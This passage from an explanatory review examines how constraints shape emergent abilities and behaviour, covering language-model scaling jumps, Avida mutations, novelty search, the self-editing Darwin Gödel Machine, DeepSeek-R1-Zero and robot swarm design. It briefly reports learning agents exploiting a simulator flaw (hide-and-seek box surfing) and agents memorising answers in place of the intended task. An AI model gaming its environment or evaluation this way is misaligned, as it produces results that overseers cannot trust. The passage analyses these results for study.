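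Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. For example, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also note that Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation for jumps in performance, and had found a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, where performance jumped even with partial credit.

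Both sides are partly right about arithmetic. For someone who needs correct sums, models go from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of sizes. But a forecaster who tracked per-token accuracy could have predicted the change. Whether the ability was predictable therefore depends partly on which measure people followed.

Later work, covered in an updated survey by Berti and colleagues, makes it harder to attribute every jump to scoring. In 2025, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. If the biographies made up too small a share of the text, or the model was too small, it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a threshold, it began to learn them. The jump also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure of how badly a model predicts text. Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to limited capacity. Below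 the threshold, they argue, a model reduces its loss more by using that capacity to learn the other text than by memorising the biographies.

Sun and Wang looked for jumps in performance across many models rather than within one family. They analysed the scores of 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Performance rose and fell gradually with size, with no sharp transition on any test. But combining models with different designs and training data could hide a jump that occurs at a different size in each family.

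In 2026, Zhao and colleagues proposed an explanation that accounts for much of the disagreement. Training involves chance, including a network's random starting weights. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed, which fixes these chance elements. Near the size where an ability appears, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs grew smoothly with size, so someone who trains a single model at each size might see a jump where the probability of success changes gradually. The runs also formed separate groups under continuous measures, so exact-match scoring didn't create the split.

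If this pattern holds for large models, developers could more accurately forecast the chance that a training run produces an ability than the result of any particular run. But measuring that chance takes many runs, and the largest models are too expensive to train hundreds of times.

The loss isn't always a reliable guide either. In 2025, Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on Basque text. They trained one version on only Basque and another on a mix that included 20% English. The two versions became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but the one with some English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar gain. The Basque-only version had quickly lost the ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and this was not apparent from its loss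 on Basque text.

These results concern how well people can forecast abilities and don't show whether an ability is emergent by the stricter standard of Krakauer and colleagues.

### Choosing rules for a target

In the inverse problem, the designer looks for rules that produce a desired behaviour. Several sets of rules may do so, or none may, and a slight change in the desired behaviour can require completely different rules. Running known rules backward is a different problem, because the rules are fixed, but it is also hard. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every repeating pattern that fills the grid, whether any state would lead to it in one tick.

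Conway chose the rules of Life to produce particular behaviour. He wanted patterns to meet his criteria for growth and the game to be able to run any program, according to *Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024). A rule of this type specifies, for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8, whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a live cell survives. These 18 yes-or-no choices give 262,144 possible rules. A computer can list them all in an instant, but judging whether one produces interesting behaviour usually requires running it.

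Designers have one advantage over forecasters because they can choose a system that is easy to predict. Designers of robot swarms, for example, can restrict their search to combinations of a few ready-made behaviours. Designers can also set a statistical target for a limited period, which avoids questions about the indefinite future.

*Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures* (Slezak and Hagh, 2026) takes this approach with simulated builders modelled on tent caterpillars, which spin communal nests from silk. The builders lay straight lines between two branches that meet at an angle. Each builder sees only what lies within a certain radius, remembers nothing, and at every step either lays a line or moves. The aim is to give the finished network a chosen overall property, such as the share of the available area it covers.

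Slezak and Hagh start with builders that choose everything at random. If the property they want doesn't emerge reliably, they change the rules, guided by a simple formula for the expected change in the property Q at each step:

⟨ΔQ⟩ = Σ p × δQ

The sum runs over all the useful actions a builder could take. For each action, p is its probability and δQ is how much it would change the property. A better rule can make useful actions more likely, more effective, or both.

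Random builders do not reach full coverage, because new lines increasingly cross areas that already have lines. Even when builders could see a branch's length away, coverage levelled off at about 85%. Under one modified rule, builders always draw a line to the farthest point they can see, which increases the effect of each line. Under another, they first estimate how much of their surroundings is already covered. If there is room, they lay the line that adds the most coverage. Otherwise, they move on.

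The researchers then ran the modified rules with different viewing distances, plotted the results, and read off the distance that should reach their target. They tested each choice in 100 new simulations with two builders:

| Property | Target | Average result | Permitted standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of area covered | 0.80 | 0.807 and 0.799 | 0.25 |
| Average line density | 7.0 | 6.7, 6.7 and 7.1 | 0.5 |
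| Curvature of the network's front edge | 0.45 | 0.46 and 0.45 | none set |

The separate results in a row come from different rules or settings. The averages are close to the targets, but the last column shows that control over individual structures varied a lot. With a standard deviation of 0.25, many networks might cover only about half the area when the target is 80%. The line-density result is much more convincing, because individual networks also stayed close to the target. The curvature figure comes from an average of 100 networks, so it doesn't show that any single network had the desired curve.

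The coverage result also shows that a rule can seem local but not be local in practice. Builders that drew lines to the farthest visible point reached 80% coverage only if they could see more than half the length of a branch. Slezak and Hagh regard seeing that far as access to global information. Builders that first checked their surroundings reached 80% coverage without needing to see as far.

This is progress on the inverse problem, but the method still has to solve the forward problem by simulation many times. People chose the new rules using the formula as a guide, and took only the final setting from the plotted curves. The builders could detect existing lines but didn't communicate or coordinate. Slezak and Hagh leave to future work the design of interactions between builders, which is the hardest part for teams of agents.

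### A proposed programme for controlled emergence

Li and colleagues want a general method that would cover drone swarms, factories and groups of AI agents. They propose three measures of success. Controllability is the probability that a system stays within its target range for a whole run. Reproducibility is how similar repeated runs are. Formalisability is the share of relevant properties, such as safety, that software can prove the system has.

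They then make three conjectures, which they call working hypotheses:

1. The more connections each unit has, the fewer units a group needs before a collective ability appears.
2. Tightening weak constraints improves controllability, reproducibility and adaptability together, but beyond some point further tightening reduces adaptability.
3. There is a minimum strength of constraint that gives enough control, and going beyond it only costs adaptability.

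To find a good strength of constraint, they combine controllability κ, reproducibility ρ and adaptability A into one score:

J = κ^θ × ρ^ψ × A^(1−θ−ψ)

The exponents θ and ψ are the weights the designer gives to controllability and reproducibility, and the remaining weight goes to adaptability. A design passes if it reaches the required controllability at or below the constraint strength that maximises J. Suppose all three measures have equal weight, and controllability and reproducibility approach their maximum five times as fast as adaptability declines. In the simple model that Li and colleagues use, J then peaks where controllability is about 91%, so the design would pass if the requirement were 90% but fail if it were 95%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who cared less about adaptability would get a different answer for the same system.

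The model also conflicts with the second hypothesis, although Li and colleagues cite it as support. Under the hypothesis, adaptability should rise at first as constraint increases, but in the model it falls from the start.

So far, this is a research plan and hasn't been tested. The paper opens with a drone swarm that fails under strict constraints but recovers within three seconds when they are relaxed by about 40%. Li and colleagues state that this example is illustrative, not an actual experiment. They also ran a small pilot, which they say tests none of the hypotheses. In one task, changing the constraints made almost no difference. In another, controllability and reproducibility seemed to fall under moderate constraints, but the pilot had only a 20–30% chance of detecting a real effect. If that fall is real, it would count against the model, in which both measures always rise as constraints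 tighten.

The planned experiments would use at least 1,000 runs at each of 20 constraint strengths. Li and colleagues state in advance that the second hypothesis fails if J has no peak between the weakest and strongest constraints, and that the third fails if controllability never levels off.

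## Which constraints stop useful behaviour from emerging?

A constraint stops a useful behaviour from emerging when it removes something the behaviour needs or closes off the routes by which a system could have reached it. The second problem is much harder to foresee than the first. A robot without arms obviously won't pick things up, but a rule against temporary setbacks can also keep a population from acquiring a skill that its members are able to perform.

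Constraints can remove five kinds of thing:

- Parts: a hide-and-seek world without ramps can't produce seekers that climb them.
- Actions: hiders that can't lock boxes can't stop seekers from dragging them away.
- Interactions: agents that never exchange messages can't divide up work by discussing it.
- Paths of learning: a ban on harmful mutations rules out every route that passes through one, even if the end of the route is allowed.
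- Outcomes: a rule that rejects answers in mixed languages removes those answers, including the correct ones.

### Too few responses

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) sets out an exact limit for constraints on actions, called the law of requisite variety. Its author, W. Ross Ashby, was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. The law applies to a regulator, which is anything that responds to disturbances to keep an outcome steady.

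Suppose that a regulator faces 12 distinct disturbances and has 3 responses. The law assumes that if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ. At least one of the 3 responses has to cover 4 or more of the disturbances, and those lead to at least 4 different outcomes. So the regulator can at best reduce the outcomes to 4. In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

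For example, suppose a draught cools a room by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and a heater can add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. If the heater always adds the largest amount that is smaller than the drop in temperature, the room ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too cold. No other way of choosing among these settings can produce fewer than four different outcomes, so training the heater's controller wouldn't help.

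The law sets a lower limit on the number of outcomes, but a regulator can't always reach it. If an engineer removes the heater's 4-degree setting, only 0 and 8 degrees remain. The law would allow as few as 6 outcomes with two settings, but this pair can't produce fewer than 8. Settings of 0 and 6 degrees would have achieved 6. The effect of removing actions therefore depends on which ones a designer removes as well as how many.

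The assumption can also fail if insulation makes the weaker draughts all feel the same, because one response can then deal with several of them and the regulator needs fewer responses. The law also counts whole sequences of responses. Choosing one of three responses twice in a row gives up to nine sequences, which would lower the limit from 4 outcomes to 2. A small set of actions therefore limits an agent less if it can combine them and learn the combinations.

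### Which actions to build in

A designer also has to decide how large each action should be, and Ashby's law doesn't help with that. A simulated animal could have a ready-made action called "eat", or it could have only muscles and a mouth. An animal with ready-made actions doesn't have to discover how to eat, but it is limited to what the designer thinks an animal needs to do.

Organisms in Geb, a simulated world that Channon and Damper describe in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, have five built-in actions: reproduce, fight, turn left, turn right and move forward. "Fight" kills whatever is in front of the organism. Each organism has a neural network that evolves without a fitness function, the formula that scores individuals in most artificial evolution. Organisms leave descendants if they reproduce before something kills them.

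Crude strategies such as "always go forwards and kill" did well early on in Geb. In every run, the first species to dominate then turned in tight circles while trying to both fight and reproduce. Its members took input from their neighbours' network outputs, and so kept each other active. They could not have done this if Geb had not allowed connections between organisms.

In *Evolving Morphological and Behavioral Diversity Without Predefined Behavior Primitives* (2008), Pichler and Cañamero tried to evolve agents without such ready-made actions. Their agents are discs that can only push themselves with small jets and set energy aside for reproduction. Evolution determines an agent's size and solidness, the number and position of its jets and sensors, and the wiring of its neural network. Hitting an obstacle damages an agent. Everything an agent has or does uses energy, which it gets by touching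 energy sources.

Pichler and Cañamero ran the simulation 85 times, and lasting populations arose in 76 runs. They sorted the agents by behaviour and found four strategies. Drifters moved fast and slowed down where there was energy. Foragers also steered towards energy sources, avoiders slowed down for energy and dodged obstacles, and all-rounders did all of this.

These strategies came from the agents' bodies and networks together. Drifters were small and light and usually had one working jet, so they couldn't turn. Foragers had no "approach food" action, but one sensor and two jets could be enough to steer them toward energy. One jet pushed the agent along, and a slightly tilted jet on the other side fired harder as it got closer to energy, bending its path into an inward spiral.

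The experiment shows that varied behaviour can evolve without ready-made actions, but not that ready-made actions would have prevented it, because Pichler and Cañamero didn't run a version of the same world that had them. They also kept some large primitives, since agents automatically feed on contact and produce a copy once they have saved enough energy. No world contained all four strategies side by side. Each run's population descended from a single founder and was fairly uniform, so the variety was mostly between runs.

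Pichler and Cañamero found no successful agents that always did the same thing, and even drifters had to evolve a sensor and adjust their response to it. In Geb, a built-in action that killed at once let agents succeed, at least for a while, without responding to their surroundings. This difference suggests an explanation, but it may not be the whole explanation because the two worlds differ in many other ways.

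Channon and Damper are more worried about fitness functions than about built-in actions. They argue that a fitness function can select only what its designer specified, so anything that emerges must come from some other part of the system. As evidence that specifying a behaviour is hard, they cite a failed attempt to evolve fish that swim in schools by other researchers, who concluded that writing a formula for good schooling could be at least as hard as programming the fish by hand.

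A fitness function that specifies a target can stop useful behaviour from emerging, but it can also leave open how to reach that target. In the Avida experiment, Lenski and colleagues specified the logic function EQU as a target, but not the programs that performed it. A fitness function is most harmful when it also penalises the steps that lead to the target.

### A ban on harmful mutations

Lenski and colleagues had found harmful mutations on some of the routes to EQU, but the populations might have done just as well by other routes. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) settled whether such mutations mattered much in the long run by forbidding them in some Avida populations and comparing these with unrestricted ones.

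Covert's dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010), describes the design. Each set of rules applied to 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms, which evolved for about 45,000 generations. All genomes had exactly 50 instructions, and each new organism had a 25% chance of having one instruction changed. The software tested every mutant on a separate virtual processor before it entered the population. The ban applied if the mutant's fitness was lower than its parent's.

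In the unrestricted populations, organisms with harmful mutations copied themselves more slowly and usually died out. The ban replaced this penalty with a hard limit by ruling out such mutations entirely. One might expect this to speed up evolution, since selection would have eliminated most of them anyway.

The ban is hard to carry out fairly. If the software undoes each harmful mutation, the population gets fewer new variants, which alone could slow its evolution. If the software keeps drawing new mutations until it finds one that isn't harmful, more of the mutations are lethal. Covert therefore tried both methods, a third that also replaced lethal mutations, and versions of the first two that allowed losses of up to 1%.

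The unrestricted populations ended with significantly higher median fitness than those under any of the five versions of the ban. Banning only lethal mutations made no significant difference, so interfering with mutations wasn't harmful in itself. When Covert banned both harmful mutations and neutral ones, which leave fitness unchanged, the populations hardly adapted.

But under every version of the ban, at least one population matched the highest fitness among the unrestricted ones. Routes to that fitness without any losses therefore existed, though most populations failed to find them.

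### How a loss opens up a gain

A harmful mutation can help later because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genome. In one of Covert's cases, a population had acquired a small improvement that let organisms copy themselves in fewer steps but made EQU very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to evolve. A later mutation replaced that improvement, which slowed copying and lowered fitness but made it feasible to evolve EQU.

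Suppose copying took 5% longer after the loss. Fitness in Avida is processing speed divided by the number of steps needed to make a copy, so it would fall by about 5%. EQU multiplies processing speed by 32, so an organism that suffered the loss and then gained EQU would be about 30 times as fit as one that had kept the small improvement, but the ban would prevent the initial loss.

The second mutation has to arrive before the first one dies out, and this rarely happens. Covert traced the ancestry of the most common final genome in each of the 50 unrestricted populations. These lines contained 22,263 mutations, of which 626 lowered fitness by more than 1% when they arose. Later mutations turned 106 of these into advantages that left the organism fitter than it had been before the loss. At the end, 53 of the 626 were still present, including 36 of the 106 that had become advantages.

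A harmful mutation can become useful later without having been necessary. To test whether populations needed these mutations, Covert restarted evolution from the organism with the mutation and from its parent without it, forbidding further harmful mutations in both cases. If the mutation was a stepping stone, an intermediate form that leads to a better one, populations that started with it should end up fitter than those that started with the parent. In a blog post about the 2013 paper, Covert says that only 11 of the 36 were necessary for further evolution, but that these changed the outcome fundamentally.

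Those 11 mutations can have occurred in at most 11 of the 50 populations, so they may not explain the whole difference in median fitness. Some of the 70 that became useful but later disappeared may have contributed too. Covert regards it as impossible to predict which harmful mutations will prove useful, so a designer can't easily write a ban with the right exceptions.

The result also depends on the mutation rate. Covert and colleagues found that the benefit of harmful mutations shrank or disappeared when they raised or lowered the rate substantially. At low rates, this is probably because the second mutation comes too late. The benefit persisted when organisms could exchange parts of their genomes.

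### When the goal misleads the search

Even when no rule bans a route, selection can block it if it favours whatever looks closest to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together. A search that rewarded only outward movement would never free the fingers. Researchers call a problem deceptive if apparent progress leads away from a solution.

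Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a neural network controlled its movement. The networks started simple and could grow as they evolved. In the goal-directed version, robots that finished closer to the goal, measured in a straight line, were more likely to reproduce. This measure rewarded robots for entering dead ends that ran towards the goal and stopped just short of it.

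The alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for ending up where few others had. The program recorded where each robot finished and compared this with the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual in their time. The novelty of a robot x was its average distance from the k most similar robots:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the robot with the i-th closest finishing place, and "dist" is the distance between two finishing places. Once many robots had crowded into a dead end, finishing there earned little, and robots that ended up elsewhere had more offspring. The program checked whether any robot had reached the goal, but used the result only as a stopping condition.

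For another comparison, Lehman and Stanley chose parents at random. The table shows the number of runs in which at least one robot solved the maze within 250,000 trials.

| How parents were chosen | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

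In the hard maze, robots had to move well away from the goal before they could reach it, and selecting for closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random. In the medium maze, selecting for closeness always succeeded eventually, but it took about three times as many trials as novelty search (an average of 56,334 against 18,274) and produced networks with almost three times as many connections.

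The last column shows where novelty search fails. With two outer walls gone, robots could wander into unlimited empty space and earn a reward by stopping somewhere slightly different, without learning anything about getting through a maze. The walls had been a useful constraint, because inside them a robot could reach new places only by learning to avoid obstacles. Selecting for closeness did no better without the walls, so giving robots more room is not enough to fix its failure in the hard maze.

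Novelty search can work even when there are many ways for a behaviour to be new. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position up to 200 times during a trial instead of once at the end, so two robots that reached the same place by different routes counted as different. Performance didn't decline significantly. They suggest that simple behaviours tend to appear first because the networks start small, which keeps the search from trying endless variations of aimless movement.

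The experiment's design still favours novelty search in two ways. First, the hard maze was built to mislead a robot that follows straight-line distance to the goal, and a designer who knew the map could have rewarded progress along the correct path instead. Second, novelty was measured by the robot's finishing position, which also determines whether it reaches the goal. A measure based on how often the robot turned, for example, might have produced many new behaviours and no solutions.

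Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary method, selecting for the goal, won't solve in a reasonable time. Goal-directed search therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition, and the important question is how common such problems are. They argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to write a measure of progress that isn't misleading. Novelty search also did better than goal-directed search on a second task, in which simulated two-legged robots learned to walk, so its advantage isn't confined to one specially drawn maze.

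### Agents that keep their weaker ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar idea to language-model agents. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented it in a 2025 paper of the same name. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold. The agent edits its own scaffold to produce a new agent, which is then tested on programming tasks. The language model's weights never change, so any improvement has to come from the scaffold.

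The system keeps an archive of every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

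Zhang and colleagues compared this system with a version that had no archive and always built on its latest agent. That version improved much less. A bad edit to the scaffold can make an agent worse at editing, and without an archive all later agents inherit the damage. With the archive, the system could return to an older agent and try a different change. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

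The version without an archive accepted losses and then couldn't go back, whereas Covert's experiment in Avida prevented them. So comparing the versions with and without an archive mainly shows the value of keeping alternatives. The two weaker ancestors are better evidence that losses can be useful, but nobody restarted the system from their parents to find out whether it would have reached the same score without them.

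The evidence is also weaker than in Avida. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, so the comparison uses very few runs, while Covert had 50 populations for each set of rules. Chance could have considerably affected which edits each version tried.

### Reasoning without examples to copy

Developers can also constrain how a language model learns by showing it how people solve problems. Before 2025, they usually trained a model to imitate worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, skipped the imitation step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model would try.

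Training started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. The reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It increasingly rechecked earlier steps and tried other approaches, although the researchers had not rewarded these habits directly. In one much-quoted response, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote that it had had an "aha moment" and started the problem again.

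These habits may not have been new. DeepSeek left out a stage of imitation, but DeepSeek-V3-Base had already learned from a vast amount of text, including examples of people correcting their own mistakes. The same difficulty arises in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds skills or brings out old ones. The experiment does show that a large model can develop long, self-correcting reasoning without a separate stage of imitating it.

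R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read. It mixed languages, often English and Chinese, within a single response, and its text was poorly laid out. The reward did not discourage this, because a correct answer earned the same reward whether or not a person could follow the reasoning.

DeepSeek reintroduced some constraints in its next model, DeepSeek-R1. It first trained the model on thousands of readable worked examples. During reinforcement learning, it added a language-consistency reward, which was higher when more of the words in the reasoning were in the intended language. This discouraged mixing languages but didn't make it impossible. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek found that the reward made performance slightly worse, but kept it because it made the reasoning more readable.

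The worked examples, by contrast, didn't visibly limit the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, higher than R1-Zero. R1 also went through more training stages, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the examples. But they don't support the idea that human examples keep a model from reasoning well, at least when reinforcement learning follows and the model can still depart from the examples.

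## When does narrowing the options help?

Narrowing the options helps when a system has too little experience, or the wrong kind, to tell good solutions from those that only look good in training. It can remove enough misleading solutions to make the system more likely to end up with one that works, though it doesn't create new ones. Some of the most direct evidence comes from robot swarms, where controllers built from a dozen ready-made modules outperformed evolved neural networks.

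### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe the trade-off with a formula. Suppose someone trains a model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and asks every trained version for a prediction at the same point x. The average squared error has three parts:

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²] + σ²

Here f(x) is the true value, y is a noisy measurement of it, f̂(x) is the model's prediction, and E means the average over samples. The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. The last, σ², is measurement noise, which no model can remove.

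A restricted model can be wrong on average and still be far more accurate than a flexible one. Suppose the true value is 10 and there is no noise. A flexible model predicts 4 after half of its training runs and 16 after the other half. Its average prediction is 10, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 36 and so is its mean squared error. A restricted model predicts 7 and 9 equally often. Its average prediction is 8, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 1, for a mean squared error of 5.

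### Twelve modules against a neural network

Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012) applied this idea to robot swarms in *AutoMoDe*. Researchers usually optimise swarm controllers in simulation, and the controllers often do worse on real robots, a difference known as the reality gap. Francesca and colleagues suspected that neural networks are flexible enough to adapt to quirks of the simulator, much as an overly flexible model adapts to accidents in its data. The parallel is loose, because the formula assumes that training and test data come from the same source, while a simulator differs systematically from reality.

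The first method, Vanilla, builds each controller from six behaviours and six conditions. The behaviours are exploring, stopping, and moving towards or away from light or other robots. The conditions depend on the colour of the floor, the number of robots nearby or chance. A controller has at most four states, each with one behaviour and up to four conditions for switching to another state. For example, a robot could approach its neighbours until it reaches a black floor and then stop, with some chance of setting off again at every step. A search algorithm chooses the behaviours and conditions, connects them and adjusts their settings.

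The rival method, EvoStick, evolves the 50 weights of a small neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. Vanilla produced better controllers than EvoStick for gathering in one place and for foraging. To check whether Vanilla's search algorithm was responsible, Francesca and colleagues used it to optimise EvoStick's network. The resulting controllers were never better than EvoStick's, so Vanilla's advantage probably came from its type of controller.

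In *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014), five researchers each invented a new task without knowing which modules Vanilla used. For each task, both methods had 200,000 simulated runs to design a controller, which the researchers then tested in ten runs with 20 real robots.

| Task | Result on real robots |
|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Vanilla significantly better; EvoStick did much worse than in simulation |
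| Spread out while staying connected | EvoStick better; Vanilla did worse than in simulation |
| Cover the arena but avoid black areas | Differences of a few centimetres |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | Vanilla significantly better; EvoStick did much worse than in simulation |
| Gather on a black circle near a light | Vanilla significantly better; both did worse than in simulation, EvoStick more so |

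Vanilla ranked significantly higher overall across the five tasks, but in the second task the modules didn't help the controller cross the reality gap.

### Human designers did better with fewer choices

The same five researchers also designed controllers by hand, with four hours for each task. On one task they could write any program, and on another they could only combine Vanilla's modules. They expected their unrestricted designs to do best, but their restricted designs did significantly better. Over the five tasks, the restricted designs ranked first and Vanilla second, ahead of the unrestricted designs and EvoStick.

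In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) reasoned that Vanilla's search algorithm must be its weak point, because people could do better with the same modules. They replaced the algorithm with one that repeatedly generates new candidates similar to the best ones so far. The new method, Chocolate, beat both Vanilla and the restricted designers in a second round of tests on the same tasks.

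In one way, the comparison between human designers is a better test of restriction than the comparison between EvoStick and Vanilla. The unrestricted designers could have reproduced any combination of the modules, so they had every option the restricted designers had. EvoStick lacks some of Vanilla's options because its network has no memory and can't keep track of a current state as Vanilla's controllers do.

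However, the modules also gave designers working parts, such as obstacle avoidance, that the free designers had to write or find for themselves. A third group that had the modules and could also write its own code would have shown whether the restriction itself helped. All five designers worked freely on the first day and with the modules on the second, so they had more practice when they used the modules. They all came from one laboratory, and Francesca and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is too narrow to represent swarm designers in general.

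### Good in simulation, barely better than chance on robots

A larger experiment tested whether better neural networks would close the gap. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared Chocolate with nine ways of evolving networks, some of which allowed hidden layers or memory. Each method designed ten controllers for each of five tasks. The two studies with human designers had tested only one controller per method and task, so they couldn't show how much a method's designs for the same task varied.

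In simulation, the networks did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On real robots, they did only marginally better than robots that wandered at random. Chocolate's performance also fell, but by less, and it was significantly better than all nine. The more advanced ways of evolving networks had no practical advantage over EvoStick.

The robots that wandered at random did about equally well in simulation and reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate. But simulated robots slid past each other and along walls, while real ones often got stuck. The simulated robots also moved in orderly circles, but this pattern broke down in the real robots, whose sensors and motors differed slightly. Optimisation had produced behaviour that depended on these details of the simulation, much as the hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes because of a flaw in their simulator.

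Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's success to its small range of possible controllers. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the size of that range while holding everything else constant. The people who wrote Chocolate's modules knew the robots, and their knowledge may have helped as much as the restriction. Hasselmann and colleagues also work in the laboratory that developed Chocolate, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

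### Restrictions that don't fit the task

The advantage of ready-made modules depends on having the right ones. Someone with experience of robot swarms has to write them, as Hasselmann points out in a doctoral thesis, and they may suit some tasks better than others. Earlier modular methods had trouble arranging robots in space, so *AutoMoDe-Mate* introduced a specialised method for such tasks. It did significantly better than both Chocolate and a method that evolves neural networks on the three tasks tested.

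Dividing a task into parts can also backfire. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues simulated robots that carried objects down a slope to a nest. A generalist made the whole journey. When specialists split the task, a "dropper" released objects at the top, and they slid into a storage area where a "collector" picked them up. They evolved each type of controller separately, then tested the controllers in pairs.

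The specialists learned their own jobs, but pairs of specialists delivered fewer objects than pairs of generalists. A pair did badly if either partner did badly, and the robots had to find and pick up each object twice. Two collectors had equal scores in training because they were never tested with a partner there, but their results differed greatly when each was paired with the best dropper. One searched the whole storage area and formed the best specialist pair, while the other circled at one side and formed the worst.

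The budgets weren't equal, however. Every controller had the same number of trials, but a generalist's trial lasted four simulated minutes and a specialist's only one, so the two specialists together had half as much simulated time as one generalist. Each type also had only three evolutionary runs, and none of the controllers ran on real robots. An earlier study by Eliseo Ferrante and colleagues did evolve specialists for a similar task, but it started from ready-made behaviours, which Leopardi and colleagues didn't use. Specialisation may therefore be easier to evolve when the basic skills are already in place.

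### A shared code with too few symbols to cheat

Restrictions can also change the structure of what emerges. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Satwik Kottur and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with two agents. One could see an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, making 64 possible objects. The other couldn't see the object but had to report two of its properties. It could ask two questions and get an answer to each, all in symbols that had no meaning at the start. Both agents earned a reward if the report was right.

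The researchers tested whether the agents would invent a compositional language, in which separate symbols stand for separate properties. Speakers of such a language can describe a red square even if they have only seen red circles and blue squares. The table shows how often the agents reported both properties correctly for objects they had not seen in training.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Could the answering agent remember the first round? | Correct on new objects |
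|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three pairs of agents were almost perfect on familiar objects, but only the last pair developed a compositional language. With 64 answer symbols, the answering agent could give every object its own name and ignore the questions. Twelve symbols used twice give 144 combinations, which is more than enough to label 64 objects. Four symbols used twice give only 16, exactly the number needed for two properties with four values each, so the answers had to depend on the questions. Without memory, the answering agent also had to treat a question the same way whether it came first or second. The last row changes both vocabulary and memory, so the table doesn't show how much each mattered.

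Later work supports part of this account. In 2019, Fushan Li and Michael Bowling found that regularly replacing the listener with a new one, which favours languages that are easy to teach, led agents to develop more structured languages. In 2020, Cinjon Resnick and colleagues tested the idea that networks develop compositional languages only if they are neither too small nor too large. The team found evidence of a minimum size but not of a maximum, which counts against the simple view that less capacity is better.

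In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents could learn to describe new combinations without a severe limit on vocabulary, provided the set of possible inputs was large enough. How compositional a language was didn't predict how well its agents generalised, although new agents learned the more compositional languages more easily. Both a small vocabulary and more varied inputs therefore seem to counter memorisation.

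### Constraints that enable

The philosopher Alicia Juarrero uses the term "enabling constraint" for a restriction that makes new things possible. English spelling, for example, rules out most strings of letters, which lets people recognise the rest as words and combine them into sentences.

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio define constraints more exactly in *Biological Organisation as Closure of Constraints* (2015). For them, a constraint influences a process but is not changed by it over the period of interest. An enzyme, for instance, speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. They argue that the constraints in an organism also maintain each other. Blood vessels direct the flow of blood, and that flow keeps the vessels' cells alive.

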